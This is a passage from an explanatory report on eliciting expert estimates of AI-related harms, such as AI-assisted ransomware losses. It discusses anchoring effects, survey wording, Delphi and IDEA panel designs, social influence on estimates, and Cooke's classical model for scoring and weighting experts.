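If the first term is tiny, the second can be much larger. Ord and colleagues' test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Suppose the argument for this number had a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it was flawed was also one in a million. The second term would be 10^−12, which is still tiny but 10^28 times larger than 10^−40.

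The same thing happens in the tail of a fitted curve. Suppose an analyst is 95% sure that the lognormal is right for the cyberattack example, and assigns the other 5% to the Pareto tail with an exponent of 1. The chance of a loss above $100 million stays at 5%, because it is 5% under both curves. The chance of a loss above $1 billion rises from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 1,400. The chance of a loss above $10 billion rises from 1 in 2.5 million to about 1 in 39,000, and almost all of that probability comes from the 5% chance that the lognormal is wrong.

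This argument is a strong reason not to believe a fitted curve's 1 in 2.5 million, but it can't supply the correct number. Somebody still has to judge how likely the model is to be wrong and how bad things could be if it is. Without a limit on the second judgment, one could justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is true of the large Delphi study, where the average chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for every risk. A 1% chance that the model is flawed could change such a figure by at most about one percentage point, so it matters much more whether the 5% itself is right.

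## How far do numbers shown beforehand move the answers?

Experts asked to estimate the losses from AI-assisted ransomware have often just seen a figure for the losses without AI. Their estimates will probably be closer to that figure than if they had not seen it. Psychologists call this effect anchoring.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration that a number shown beforehand can move people's estimates in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Dividing the gap between the estimates by the gap between the numbers on the wheel (the anchors) gives 20/55, or 36%.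 This ratio can be used to compare experiments, and it would be 0% if the anchor had no effect.

The anchor can also be part of the question. O'Hagan asked roughly 180 people on his training courses how likely it was that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims at the 2011 census, and how likely it was that they had more than 2 million. He chose at random which question each person got first. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* reports that those who started with 8 million gave higher probabilities on average for both questions. This held in all ten courses apart from one reversal. A panel asked first about losses above $10 billion will probably give higher probabilities than one asked first about losses above $1 billion.

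### Why a number has this effect

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number and adjust, but stop too soon. In another of their experiments, some students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, while others got the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, and the correct answer is 40,320. The students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

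Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler (1997) attributed anchoring to selective recall. In their account, an expert asked whether losses could exceed $10 billion thinks of ways this might happen, such as a flaw in software that thousands of firms use. The expert still has these in mind when giving an estimate, which pulls it toward $10 billion.

People may also be learning from the number, which can be reasonable. A researcher who mentions $10 billion probably has a reason, so someone who knows little should move their estimate towards it. Psychologists still disagree about how much of this behaviour is a mistake. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) cites critics of the research on biases, and also the criticism that statisticians ignore how a question's framing affects the answers.

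Experiments can partly separate these explanations. If people only learned from the number, an obviously random one should have no effect, but the wheel of fortune changed their answers. If people adjust too little because they don't try hard enough, paying or warning them should help. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich (2005) found that it did when people had come up with the starting number themselves, but not when the researcher had supplied it. If selective recall is at work, the number should affect which ideas come to mind most easily. Mussweiler and Strack (2000) asked people whether the average temperature in Germany was above or below either 20°C or 5°C. People asked about 20°C then recognised summer words faster, and those asked about 5°C recognised winter words faster.

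Selective recall probably explains much of the effect of supplied numbers, while too little adjustment matters more when experts start from their own first guess. Experts ought to learn from a baseline in a briefing, unlike a random number, so the size of the shift alone can't show whether they have moved too far.

### Specialists in their own field

Expertise seems to reduce anchoring only slightly. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) had estate agents and business students visit a house and estimate its value, and gave them information packs with different asking prices. Kahneman calculates in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that the agents' estimates moved by 41% of the difference in asking price, and the students' by 48%. An asking price is some evidence of what a house is worth, so part of the agents' 41% could be sensible. But the agents denied that the price had influenced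 them.

Numbers shown beforehand can shift answers even when, unlike asking prices, they carry no information. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and roll a pair of dice loaded to total either 3 or 9. They then said whether the sentence should be longer or shorter than that number of months, and how long it should be. The average sentence was about five months for those who rolled a 3 and eight months for those who rolled a 9, so the shift was around half the gap between the two numbers.

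According to *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022), geoscientists had noticed for decades that experts in their field disagreed, but only in the last twenty years or so have they formally linked some of this disagreement to habits of thought rather than differences in knowledge. A panel on AI harms could likewise mistake the effect of seeing different numbers beforehand for a difference in knowledge. If all its members had seen the same number, they would look more united than they are. For example, suppose the highest estimate would have been ten times the lowest, but everybody moves 40% of the way to the number they saw, on a logarithmic scale. The highest estimate is then only about four times the lowest.

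None of these specialists had to estimate the size of a disaster that has never happened. If people rely more on a supplied number when they know less, such a number may sway experts on AI harms more than it sways estate agents.

### Where an AI panel meets anchors

The baseline is the most obvious anchor in the ransomware study, but the experts' own earlier answers are anchors too. An expert who has just estimated 150 gangs for the weakest AI will probably start from 150 at the next capability level. In the second round, everyone also starts from their first-round answers.

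Reviewers face the same problem, because Murray and colleagues sent them finished baseline models. A reviewer who would have answered 30% without seeing the model might accept 50% as reasonable. The reviewer who caught all three falsified probabilities in the test described earlier shows that people can reject a number they are shown. To measure anchoring, the researchers would have to send one reviewer a model containing 30% and another the same model containing 50%, then compare their corrections.

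Briefings often include earlier forecasts. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters and specialists estimated the chances of human extinction and other disasters. The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%. The AI experts' final median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters, who were given the same list, ended up at 0.38%. The experts may also have known those estimates already. Because everyone in the tournament got the list, nobody can tell how much difference it made.

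### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The same project found a much larger shift among the public. Its report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023), describes a survey of 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, which were between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

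The researchers then asked the same group again, but first showed them ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then had to fill in X in a "1-in-X" chance of each disaster. The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

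The first of these is a reduction by a factor of 750,000. In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. A safeguard that seems well worth its price at the higher estimate could seem far too expensive at the lower one.

The researchers introduced the examples and a new answer format at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much of the fall came from each. The examples contained some very small numbers, which may have acted as anchors, but the new format could also have affected the answers by itself. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) points out that percentages need decimals below 1%. Somebody who considers extinction extremely unlikely might write "1%" in one format and "1 in a million" in the other, and mean the same thing by both. People also misread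 the "1 in X" format, sometimes taking 1 in 700 for a higher risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is larger.

Four randomly assigned groups could separate the effects of the two changes. Two groups would answer in percentages and two as "1 in X", with one group in each pair seeing the examples. Separate groups would also remove the problem that the same people answered twice. People asked again, this time with a list of rare events, could reasonably suspect that their first answer had been too high.

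Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In a follow-up, the researchers removed the lowest probability from the examples, and several people chose the lowest one left. Karger says this could mean that they were badly calibrated, or that they just wanted to say the risk was very low. If they only meant "very low", their number depended more on which examples were listed than on how likely they thought extinction was.

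This doesn't show that either the original 5% or the later 1 in 15 million is right. If the risk stayed constant, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 would mean humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, whereas a typical mammal species lasts around a million. A 5% chance would mean only about 1,500 years, although humanity has already survived for some 300,000. One can defend the 5% by pointing to new dangers, such as AI or engineered viruses, but 1 in 15 million is harder to defend.

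When the interview appeared in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the second version on superforecasters or experts. Experts who have already thought about a probability should change their answers less than the public did. But even if the new wording divided their answers by only 750, instead of by 750,000 as it did for the public, the experts' 6% for extinction from any cause would fall to 1 in 12,500.

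### Wording in surveys of AI researchers

Changing only the wording of a question has affected AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction much less. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys these researchers about the future of AI, randomly assigns them different versions of its questions. Its *FAQ* reports that the median answer to each of its three extinction questions in 2023 was either 5% or 10%.

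*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey in which the median estimate was 5% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median was 10% when the question specified that the cause would be human inability to control advanced AI. The higher figure is odd, because adding a cause can't make an outcome more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and many gave round numbers, so a small difference between the groups could move the median from 5% to 10%. The more specific question may also have brought to mind a vivid route to disaster.

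This survey can't rule out an effect like the one in the public experiment, because all three questions asked for a percentage. AI Impacts tested whether different wording changed the answers, but not whether a different way of writing small probabilities would.

Changing the question's wording, without showing any misleading number, made a bigger difference to the researchers' timelines. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. When the question asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The researchers' answers also implied later dates when the survey asked for the probability by a given year than when it asked for the year matching a given probability.

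### What reduces anchoring

Asking for the extremes before the best guess can keep experts from anchoring on their own best guess, but not on a number in the briefing. In the online experiments described earlier, it didn't change the width of the ranges.

Teaching people about anchoring can reduce its effect, at least among software developers. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) tested 410 of them in their own companies. They saw a high or a low productivity figure and then estimated the productivity of their own projects. The figure shifted estimates by 1.19 standard deviations among those who hadn't attended a workshop on biases and by 0.72 among those who had, so the workshop removed less than half of the effect.

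Another option is to ask experts why the number might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or a low figure. When the experts first had to give reasons against the figure, it influenced them much less. Selective recall would predict this, because the counterarguments bring other facts to mind. The organizers of a ransomware panel could do the same with little extra effort by asking for one reason why each baseline might be too high and one why it might be too low.

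Showing a high and a low reference case together should keep the answers from drifting in one direction. The follow-up to the public survey suggests that the list also has to extend beyond any answer an expert might want to give, since people may treat its lowest entry as the lowest possible answer. Well-chosen references can improve an estimate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings were probably more dangerous and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. This is only one example, and he said nobody yet knew whether references help on average.

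Researchers can also assign briefings at random. This needs no deception when published figures disagree, as they do for ransomware. Half the panel could see a police estimate and the other half a security vendor's, and the difference between their answers would show how much the choice of source matters. With nine experts, the test is weak. If their answers typically vary threefold, splitting them into groups of five and four will reliably detect only an effect larger than about fourfold. Researchers could detect smaller effects by giving every expert the high figure for some factors and the low figure for others. Ten factors would produce 90 answers, enough to detect an effect of about 1.6-fold if the answers were independent.

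The most informative remedy is to ask experts for an estimate before showing them any number. Suppose an expert first estimates 900 gangs, then sees a baseline of 100 and changes the estimate to 300, which is halfway to the baseline on a logarithmic scale. The researcher can then ask why and publish both answers. The first answer may also become an anchor, but it comes from the expert's own knowledge.

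### When experts should follow the baseline

Hiding the baseline has a cost, because it may be the best evidence the expert will get. Somebody who knows how ransomware gangs work may have no idea how many there are. If the expert's error and the baseline's error are independent, and both are measured on a logarithmic scale, the best weight to give the baseline is:

weight = (expert's error)² / [(expert's error)² + (baseline's error)²]

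Suppose an expert's unaided estimate of the number of gangs without AI is typically off by a factor of 10, and the baseline by a factor of 3. The expert should then move 81% of the way to the baseline. An expert who moved only 41% of the way, like the estate agents, would be giving the baseline too little weight.

The answer changes when experts are asked how many gangs there would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task in the study. A baseline from before attackers used AI might be off by a factor of 30 in that scenario. If the expert's own error were still a factor of 10, the right weight on the baseline would be 31%, so a shift of 41% toward it would be too large.

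Asking how many times more gangs there would be with AI lets the expert use the baseline without treating it as a forecast. But any error in the baseline then carries over in full to the final number. To avoid relying on either approach alone, the panel could first give estimates for the hardest capability level, before anyone has seen a baseline, and then see the baseline and give the multiple. For the ten factors in the ransomware study, this would add ten answers to the fifty that each expert already gave per round.

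## What happens when experts see one another's estimates?

Experts on a panel usually see their colleagues' estimates after giving a first estimate of their own. Their estimates in the next round tend to be closer together. The experts may have learned something from one another, or they may simply have moved towards the middle, and it's impossible to tell which from the new estimates alone.

### Four ways of sharing answers

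| Arrangement | Seen before the first answer | Seen afterwards | Names | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Nothing from the others | A summary of answers and reasons after each round | Hidden | Average or median of separate final answers |
| IDEA | Nothing from the others | Everyone's answers and reasons, then a discussion | Usually code names on the answers, but people talk openly | Average of separate second answers |
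| SHELF | Nothing from the others | Everyone's answers, then a discussion | Open | One distribution that the group agrees on |
| Live display | All answers so far | The same display, constantly updated | Usually hidden | The answers that stand when the exercise closes |

In a Delphi study, experts communicate only through the organisers. The 272 experts in the large Delphi study saw their peers' ratings and comments without names, and could then change their own ratings. Anonymity keeps experts from deferring to the most famous person on the panel and lets them change their answers without embarrassment. However, they can't ask a colleague what a comment meant until the next round.

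The IDEA protocol lets experts discuss their estimates with one another. The ransomware experts did this in an online workshop between the two rounds. They made their second estimates alone, so someone who lost an argument could still keep their original estimate.

In SHELF, the Sheffield framework, the experts also start with private judgments, but they finish with a single distribution. They don't have to hold the same beliefs, because the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Suppose eight experts put the chance of a loss above $10 billion at 1% and a ninth puts it at 20%. An equal average would be about 3%, but the group could settle on 1% or 10%, depending on how good the ninth expert's reasons are. This lets the group weigh the reasons given in the discussion, but it also gives a forceful speaker more influence than the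 other arrangements do, and the facilitator has to limit that influence.

Theodore Gordon and Adam Pease (2006) described a live version of Delphi without rounds. Experts log in, see the group's current answer and the reasons behind it, and can change their own answer as often as they like. This is fast, but the last of nine experts to log in sees eight answers before giving their own, so the organisers can't learn what that expert would have said alone. They can avoid this by hiding the group's answer and reasons from each expert until that expert has entered an answer.

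### Learning from colleagues and drifting towards them

Suppose five experts estimate the average damage from a successful ransomware attack. Four answer $450,000, $500,000, $550,000 and $600,000, and the fifth answers $5 million. The mean of their estimates is $1.42 million.

The fifth expert may have misread the question and given the total for ten attacks. If so, this expert changes the answer to $500,000 after the group compares reasons, and the average falls to $520,000. The answers now agree more closely because the expert has corrected a mistake. Saeri and colleagues say one purpose of their repeated rounds is to let experts correct their answers when they differ only because they misunderstood a definition.

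The fifth expert may instead have handled cases in which the gang destroyed the victim's backups, while the other four assumed that the backups would work. Then the other four should revise their estimates, and the best estimate may be well above $1.42 million. The experts would see the same five numbers in both cases.

Answers can also converge when nobody has learned anything. Suppose five experts put the number of gangs at 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120, and the true number is 110. They see the average, 80, and each moves halfway towards it, to 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The average is still 80, no closer to the true number, and the range of estimates no longer includes 110.

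A simple identity describes what has happened:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their answers

before: 900 = 1,700 − 800

after: 900 = 1,100 − 200

When experts see one another's estimates and move towards the middle, their individual estimates can become more accurate on average even if the group's average does not improve. Experiments that score individuals can therefore make sharing look better than experiments that score the group. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, for example, people in groups of six guessed proportions over three rounds. The median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8, on a scale from 0 to 100. Moving towards the middle could alone produce a fall like this. Almost all of the fall came the first time people saw the others' answers, so a third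 round added little.

### Experiments on shared estimates

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) also scored the group. They recruited 144 students in Zurich and ran 12 sessions of 12. Each student sat alone at a computer and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006. They answered each question five times in a row. They earned money for every answer within 40% of the truth, so they gained nothing by agreeing with the others.

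The students saw nothing between answers for two of the questions, the average of the group's last answers for another two, and a chart of everyone's answers so far for the remaining two. The researchers rotated the questions so four groups answered each question under each condition.

When students saw one another's answers, the spread within the group fell sharply, but the error of the group's average hardly changed. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's answers. The researchers measured this by counting how many of the 12 answers lay on each side of the truth and taking the smaller count, so 6 means the truth is in the middle and 0 means it is outside the range. This score was about one point lower when students saw others' answers, and it fell more when they saw the average than when they saw the full chart. Seeing others' answers also made the students more confident.

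Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) got a more favourable result online with 1,360 people. Participants made an estimate, saw the average answer of the people they were connected to, and revised their estimate. In some groups everyone had the same number of connections, while in others one person was connected to everybody else. According to *On the graph theory of majority illusions*, both the individuals and the group's average became significantly more accurate in the groups with equal connections. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* reports that the groups with a central person were more likely to become less accurate.

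Discussion under the IDEA protocol has also worked fairly well. In a 2018 study, Hemming and colleagues divided 76 people into eight groups and asked them to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. People's answers were more accurate after they discussed their first ones with their group, partly because the discussion cleared up ambiguous wording. But no group answered twice without a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the questions a second time.

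### Why the results differ

One reason is that accurate people may change their answers less. *Cultural selection* and similar papers report only the outcome, but *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* examined who changed their answers. When clinicians saw their peers' answers in equal networks, the less accurate ones revised theirs by more. In the gang example, suppose the experts who said 100 and 120 keep their answers while the others move halfway to 80. The average then rises from 80 to 86, closer to the true 110. If everyone instead moves halfway towards a central person who said 40, the average falls to 60.

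This mechanism works only if accurate people have some sense that they are accurate. Clinicians can get it from seeing how their patients fare. Nobody has had that kind of feedback on catastrophic losses from AI, so the experts who keep their estimates may simply be stubborn. Most experts also have good reason to feel unsure about a 1-in-1,000 loss, and unsure experts may follow whoever sounds certain. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* reports two experiments in which other people's confidence had the most influence on participants whose own confidence was low.

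*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) models the Zurich experiment and argues that it makes no sense to ask whether social influence helps in general, because the effect depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start. A few of the Zurich students' first answers were enormous, which raised the average. Switzerland registered 198 murders in 2006, and the students' average first answer was 838. Their geometric mean, which averages on a logarithmic scale and so gives much less weight to huge guesses, was 174. Students who saw the ordinary average therefore tended to raise their answers. This slightly reduced the groups' error because typical answers were somewhat too low on all six questions. Seeing the same kind of average would have made a group less accurate if its typical answer was already too high.

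In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Groups did better with equal influence among members when the first answers had thin tails, and with unequal influence when a few answers were extremely high. The researchers treat influence as relatively equal in Delphi and less equal in open discussion, because talkative or persuasive people carry more weight there.

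This result is not a good reason to let one expert dominate the panel, even though estimates of AI losses often include a few extremely high values. Suppose eight experts expect a yearly loss of $100 million and the ninth expects $10 billion, which gives an equally weighted average of $1.2 billion. Now give a third of the weight to one expert chosen at random, and divide the rest equally among all nine. The estimate falls to $833 million if the favoured expert is one of the eight, which happens eight times out of nine, and rises to $4.1 billion if it is the ninth.

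If the true loss is about $100 million, unequal influence brings the group closer to it eight times out of nine. The theoretical model in the 2022 paper measures how often the group gets closer. But the average over the nine possibilities is still $1.2 billion, so unequal influence adds only random variation. If the ninth expert is right, unequal influence takes the group further from the truth eight times out of nine.

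### An average, all the curves, or reasons alone

Experts who saw only the mean, $1.2 billion, could not tell that the ninth expert had estimated $10 billion, because nine estimates of $1.2 billion would give the same mean. The median would not show it either, because it would be $100 million whether the ninth expert estimated $101 million or $10 billion.

Showing experts the mean rather than the median also affects the next round. Suppose that nobody learns anything new about ransomware, but everyone moves halfway to the displayed number on a logarithmic scale. If they see the mean, the eight matching estimates rise to $346 million each, the ninth falls to $3.5 billion, and the new mean is $693 million. If they see the median, the eight estimates don't change, the ninth falls to $1 billion, and the new mean is $200 million. The two new means differ by a factor of more than three.

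Plotting all nine curves on a logarithmic axis shows one expert far from the rest. Showing every answer also makes simple mistakes easier to spot. Lorenz and colleagues removed five answers by one student that were a thousand times larger than the next highest, apparently because the student had confused metres with kilometres. In a group of 12, one such answer can make the average meaningless.

Experts can also exchange reasons without numbers. Gene Rowe and George Wright (1996) compared this with showing people averages and with simply asking them again. People who saw only reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes were more likely to be towards the truth. We would expect this if reasons carry information and averages mostly add pressure to conform. Reasons alone can still leave a misunderstanding in place, since two experts may both write "losses could be very large"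 when one means $500 million and the other means $50 billion.

Experts also have to explain how they got their numbers. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) put the ransomware study's questions to panels of five simulated experts, language models given different professional roles. (Tobias Lorenz is not the Jan Lorenz of the Zurich experiment.) The instructions listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The experts were meant to estimate the size of the payment when a victim pays, but on one panel, four of the five multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. The fifth read the question as intended and answered $575,000.

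The summary then gave a minimum of $170,000, a mean of $254,000 and a maximum of $575,000, with a note that one expert was much higher than the rest. The fifth simulated expert cut its answer to $275,000 on the grounds that it had been an outlier. On another panel, run on a different model, four of the five made the same mistake, but the one with the intended reading kept its answer and correctly suspected that the others had mixed in the chance of payment. The written reasons may explain the difference, since at least one on the second panel showed the multiplication and none on the first did.

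Human experts may not give way as easily as a language model. But the example shows that seeing a summary of the panel's numbers can lead the only expert with the correct answer to abandon it. Organisers should therefore ask experts for their calculations as well as their estimates.

### How much the ransomware panel converged

Lorenz and Fritz also re-analysed the answers of the nine human experts. A measure of how far apart the experts were fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between the two rounds, a drop of about a quarter. They call the measure "within-panel numeric convergence" but give no formula. They treat the fall as movement towards the panel's average, so lower values must mean closer agreement. If the measure is the standard deviation divided by the mean, a common choice, estimates averaging 100 gangs would have had a standard deviation of 73 in the first round and 55 in the second.

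The experts moved towards one another but still disagreed a good deal. The drop in disagreement doesn't show how much of the movement came from better information, and the experts' written reasons don't help much either. Lorenz and Fritz had a language model sort the reasons from both rounds, and only 0.6% mentioned the panel's average or the feedback. The experts may have responded to arguments and seen no need to mention the numbers, or the numbers may have influenced them without their noticing, as with the estate agents who denied that the asking price had affected their valuations.

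When experts' estimates converge, the tail of the results can change more than the middle. The ransomware simulation draws an equal share of its runs from each expert, so 11% would come from the expert in the example above who expects $10 billion. If that expert sees the panel's median of $100 million and lowers the estimate to $1 billion, losses near $10 billion may almost disappear from the results, even though the panel's median stays the same.

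### A display for tail questions

For rare, large losses, each expert should first privately estimate the chance that a loss exceeds a few fixed amounts, such as $1 billion and $10 billion, and write a short note explaining how they reached each number. The organisers can then circulate the notes without the numbers, so that experts can correct misreadings before they know how their estimates compare with the others'. These corrected estimates are the best record of what the experts believed independently.

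The experts should see the numbers only after that, as nine separate exceedance curves without names, an average or confidence ratings. Both axes should be logarithmic, so that a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance look clearly different. The discussion can begin with the highest and lowest curves, and each expert should then revise alone, as in the IDEA protocol. This sequence combines findings from different experiments, mostly on ordinary questions with known answers, so it is a reasonable starting point but not a proven method. It also takes more of the experts' time, and a panel with 50 questions could use it only for the few that most affect the tail.

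A panel that needs a single agreed distribution can still use SHELF. But if it publishes only that distribution, readers can't tell whether all nine experts believed it or it was a compromise between eight who expected $100 million and one who expected $10 billion.

Whatever the arrangement, the organisers should keep the first-round answers and publish them beside the final ones. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that, in simulated panels, the first-round spread is a better sign of uncertainty than the final spread. The Zurich experiment suggests the same is true for people. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* warns that answers can cluster around a biased value after people have seen one another's estimates, which looks like agreement.

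First-round answers still contain the misreadings that discussion removes, so they should not simply replace the later ones. A reader who has both sets can see that one expert went from $5 million to $500,000 after noticing a mistake about the unit, and that another went from $10 billion to $1 billion without giving a reason. The first change should stand, but the second is a good reason to rerun the calculation with the original $10 billion.

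Both rounds are also needed to identify who resisted the group's influence, which *Improving Collective Estimations* proposes taking into account when combining the answers. If data on AI-assisted losses eventually arrives, researchers can use both rounds to check whether the discussion made the estimates better or worse. They could seldom do this now, because few panels release each expert's estimates. With code names, panels could publish both rounds without revealing who changed their mind.

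## How are a few experts' estimates tested and combined?

After the experts give their final answers, analysts must decide how much to trust each expert and how to combine the distributions. Murray and colleagues gave the nine ransomware experts equal weight. The main alternative is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book. It gives more weight to experts who score well on test questions with known answers.

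### Scores and weights

The experts answer calibration questions, also called seed questions, as well as the panel's main questions. The calibration questions come from the experts' own field, and the organisers know the answers or soon will. For each question, an expert usually gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

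Let *N* be the number of questions, *p* the share of answers that should fall in a bin, and *s* the share that did. The organisers calculate

T = 2N × sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p)

where an empty bin counts as zero. T is zero when the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large through bad luck, and it comes from a standard chi-squared test:

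calibration score = P(chi-squared with 3 degrees of freedom > T)

An expert could do well on this test with ranges too wide to be useful, so the classical model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the organisers take the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and extend it by 10% at each end. If *r* is the share of this interval that a bin covers, then

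information score = average over the questions of [sum over the four bins of p × ln(p/r)]

The information score is zero for an expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole interval. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off.

In this example, two experts answer ten questions. To keep the arithmetic short, every question has an interval from 0 to 100, and each expert gives the same three percentiles every time.

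| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Percentiles | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in the four bins | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 3, 2 |
| T | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.155 | 0.016 |
| Weight | 91% | 9% |

B's ranges are a third as wide as A's, and B's information score is five times higher. But B's 90% ranges missed five of the ten answers, which lowers B's calibration score far more than the narrow ranges raise its information score.

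The result is also fragile. Suppose two of the three answers below 40 had been 45. They would still lie between A's 5th percentile and median, so A's scores would not change. But B would have missed three answers instead of five, which would raise B's calibration score to 0.31 and give B 70% of the weight.

### What ten questions can detect

Ten questions are usually enough to reveal gross overconfidence. Suppose the truth exceeds an expert's 95th percentile on a quarter of questions, as the miss rate of typical 90% ranges would imply. The chance that this never happens in ten questions is only 6%.

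These questions are a much weaker test of the extreme tail. Suppose true values exceed an expert's 99th percentiles 5% of the time, so the expert expects extreme losses to be five times rarer than they are. The chance that ten questions show no exceedance is 0.95^10, or 60%. It takes 59 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If true values exceed the expert's 99.9th percentiles 0.5% of the time, it takes 598 questions.

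A single exceedance is weak evidence that the 99th percentiles are wrong, because even correct ones would produce at least one exceedance in 59 questions 45% of the time. With 82 questions, the organisers could treat three exceedances as a warning. Correct percentiles would produce at least that many about 5% of the time, and the faulty ones 78% of the time. But few experts would answer 82 test questions before starting on the real ones.

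Experts normally don't give a 99th percentile in the classical model. The model has one bin for everything above the 95th, so a true value just above an expert's 95th percentile counts the same as one a hundred times larger. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, list "tail insensitive" among the reasons for choosing the model's measure of information. That makes sense for comparing experts across very different quantities, but it means that two experts who agree up to the 95th percentile get identical scores even if one thinks the worst attack in a thousand would cost $750 million and the other $5 billion.

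The chi-squared test also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose all ten concern ransomware in the next quarter, and the police shut down the largest gang. Most of the answers may then be unusually low, and this one surprise will make a well-calibrated expert look badly calibrated. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated panels with related questions. At a threshold that should reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts, the usual score rejected up to 68%. In three real studies from the social sciences, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

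Asking more questions of the same kind can't fully solve this. In Calleo's model, if the experts' errors on every pair of questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of questions is equivalent to at most about 15 independent ones, far fewer than the 59 above.

### Questions about AI and cybercrime that resolve within months

A panel on AI-assisted ransomware could ask how many victims the gangs will name on their leak sites next quarter, or what average ransom payment an incident-response firm will publish in its next report. It could also ask how many entries the US cybersecurity agency CISA will add to its public list of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The answers will be known within about three months, though the first two depend on what criminals and victims choose to reveal.

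Scores on hacking benchmarks are the obvious candidates for test questions about AI capabilities. Lorenz and Fritz used them to test language models, withholding one AI system's success rate and asking the models to estimate it from the other systems' results. The same questions would work for people if the score was so new that nobody on the panel had seen it. The questions aren't trivial, since guessing the average of the other systems' success rates was off by 12 to 20 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

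Skill on such questions may not carry over to estimating rare, large harms. Someone can predict the number of victims next quarter well because it will resemble the last one, and still not know what gangs would do with a far more capable AI system. The benchmark questions have a similar weakness, since someone can forecast a model's score without knowing anything about criminals.

Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect real knowledge within a field. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment by Cooke and Louis Goossens with teachers and students at a technical training institution. On technical questions, the teachers had significantly better calibration and information scores. But experience could teach the answers to those questions, and nobody has experience of a catastrophe caused by AI.

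The best calibration questions would therefore be about extremes. For example, a panel could estimate the largest single loss that any firm will disclose in the next quarter. If there are 100 serious attacks in that quarter, the largest loss is roughly a 1-in-100 event, so even one answer tests a part of the distribution that ordinary questions rarely test.

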